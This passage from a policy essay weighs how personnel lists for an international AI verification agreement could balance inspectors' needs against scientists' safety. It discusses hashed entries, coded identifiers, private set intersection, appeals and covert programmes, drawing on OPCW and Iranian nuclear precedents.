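If each reader independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the list in any year, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 39 per cent with 50 readers and about 10 per cent with ten. But restricting the list to ten readers would mean that fewer inspectors could notice a false entry.

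The list could stay in the host state, where inspectors could read it in a secure room but not take a copy. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows something similar for sensitive plans and photographs, which can stay locked up at the facility. However, the host state could change the list between visits. To reveal any changes, inspectors could take away a cryptographic hash of each entry, which would no longer match if the entry were altered.

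A hash of a name alone offers little protection, because anyone with 10,000 likely names could hash them all in moments and look for matches. The state would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only when inspectors asked to see the entry. But under this system, inspectors could not run their own monthly employment checks or compare lists from different countries, and the state might learn whom they suspected from the entries they asked to see.

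**Coded identifiers.** The verification body could hold an entry for "person 4172", with a role and employer, while the host state kept the key linking codes to names. Inspectors could still count staff and choose interviewees at random. But they could not see that a well-known engineer was missing, which is one of the easiest omissions to detect when names are visible. A detailed entry could also identify someone without the key, since anyone in the industry could name a company's only pretraining lead. If roles were removed to prevent this, inspectors could not interview the most important people first.

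**Encrypted matching.** Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one version, each side converts every name into a number x and raises it to a secret power, a for the state and b for the verification body. They exchange the results, and each side raises the other's numbers to its own power. Since

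(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

the final numbers match if the names match. The calculations use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards from xᵃ to a.

The body could use this to find which people credited on a famous model were missing from a state's declaration. It could also match one country's reported departures with another's arrivals. The method needs an exact identifier because spellings of names vary. The UN Security Council lists nine alternative spellings for one Iranian general, Hosein Salimi. A dishonest user could submit every name from a large conference and learn almost every name on the list, so the agreement would have to cap the number of names in each comparison.

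Matching also reveals nothing about people whose names inspectors do not already have, and it cannot show that an entry is true. To match lists, the parties would need a computer that neither side could tamper with. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, for running privacy-preserving computations to check AI work. The parties could use the same facility to compare lists.

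**Limits on stored data.** A list used to check employment need not include home addresses, photographs, relatives' names or travel plans. Leaving them out would hardly hinder inspectors as long as they could reach people through an employer or a national agency. Work histories are a harder choice, because they help inspectors connect related departures but also help an attacker choose which team to target. The host state could store the histories and open them only when a group of departures needed explaining, though inspectors would then have trouble spotting the group. Deleting interview notes after a few years would also protect people, but inspectors would lose old answers that might contradict new ones.

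**Penalties for leaks.** The OPCW's director-general can discipline staff who break confidentiality and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. Penalties barely hinder verification, unless they are so severe that inspectors become afraid to share suspicions with colleagues. But they do little against foreign spies. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked beside its headquarters.

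Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so someone who had to move house after a leak might have nobody to claim compensation from. An AI agreement could provide a fund for relocation and protection. Logs of who opened each entry would help investigators trace a leak and help the verification body answer a false accusation.

The best combination is probably for the host state to keep the full list while the verification body holds hashes of its entries and uses encrypted matching to look for omissions. Inspectors would learn a person's name when they chose that person for an interview. The verification body could not independently check employment under this arrangement, so the host state's agency would have to run those checks and let inspectors audit a random sample.

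### Consent, appeal and removal

Listing cannot depend on consent, because anyone planning to join a covert project would refuse. An agreement can still require employers to warn people before they take a job that would put them on the list. People who did the work before the agreement never had the chance to turn it down for that reason, which is a reason to keep their duties light and to tell them exactly what data the state holds about them.

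Letting people see their own entries would also reduce mistakes. After the June 2025 war, media reports named Mahdi Zakerian Amiri as a scientist who had died. The Institute for Science and International Security could find only an international relations specialist by that name. An Iranian government letter listed the dead man as Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, a 33-year-old AI specialist. The Institute could not resolve the discrepancy. A similar error on a personnel list could lead inspectors, or an attacker, to the wrong person.

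UN sanctions show how badly removal from a list can work. Iran Watch records that Fakhrizadeh came off the list in October 2023, nearly three years after his death, and only because the sanctions on Iran had expired. The Security Council put him back in September 2025 when it restored the sanctions, along with Abbasi-Davani, who had been dead for three months. An independent UN Ombudsperson reviews requests for removal, but only from people on the separate al-Qaida and Islamic State list. People on other UN sanctions lists must use a weaker procedure that leaves the decision to governments.

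A covered person should be able to appeal first to the national agency and then to an independent panel, with a deadline for each decision. Good grounds would include mistaken identity, wrong dates and failure to meet the experience threshold. A state planning to cheat might encourage and support appeals by its best engineers, so the verification body would need to see the evidence and be able to object.

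Danger to the person is a different kind of ground for challenging an entry, since it does not show that the listing was wrong. Someone who has received threats could have her entry sealed, so that only two or three named inspectors could open it. Deleting the entry would make her harder to trace if she vanished, and would leave any copies that others had already made. Because copies cannot be recalled, appeals should take place before an entry leaves the national agency wherever possible.

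### Secrecy and covert projects

The secrecy that protects scientists also helps a government hide what they are doing. Iran's own documents support this. When its leaders scaled down their nuclear weapons programme in 2003, the scientists in charge planned to divide the work into overt and covert parts. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes Tehranchi assuring his colleagues that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease". Several of these men held university posts, which gave them an innocent reason to publish, train students and buy equipment. A rule that kept inspectors away from professors for their own safety would have helped keep the covert work hidden.

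A state can hide a scientist from the public without hiding him from inspectors. An agreement could keep his name out of declarations and still oblige the state to produce him for a private interview within a few days of a request. If the state refused, citing his safety, the inspectors could offer to meet him in a neutral country or over a secure link. A second refusal would count against the state. An inspector who meets a scientist could still betray him, and this risk is greatest for people in military programmes.

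Being listed could also give people some protection. Under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January and promise not to attack them. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly promise not to attack the people each declares or their families. The promise would not bind a government outside the agreement, and a party might break it in a war. Still, it would give engineers whom a state asked to work in secret a reason to insist on being listed, because it would cover only declared people.
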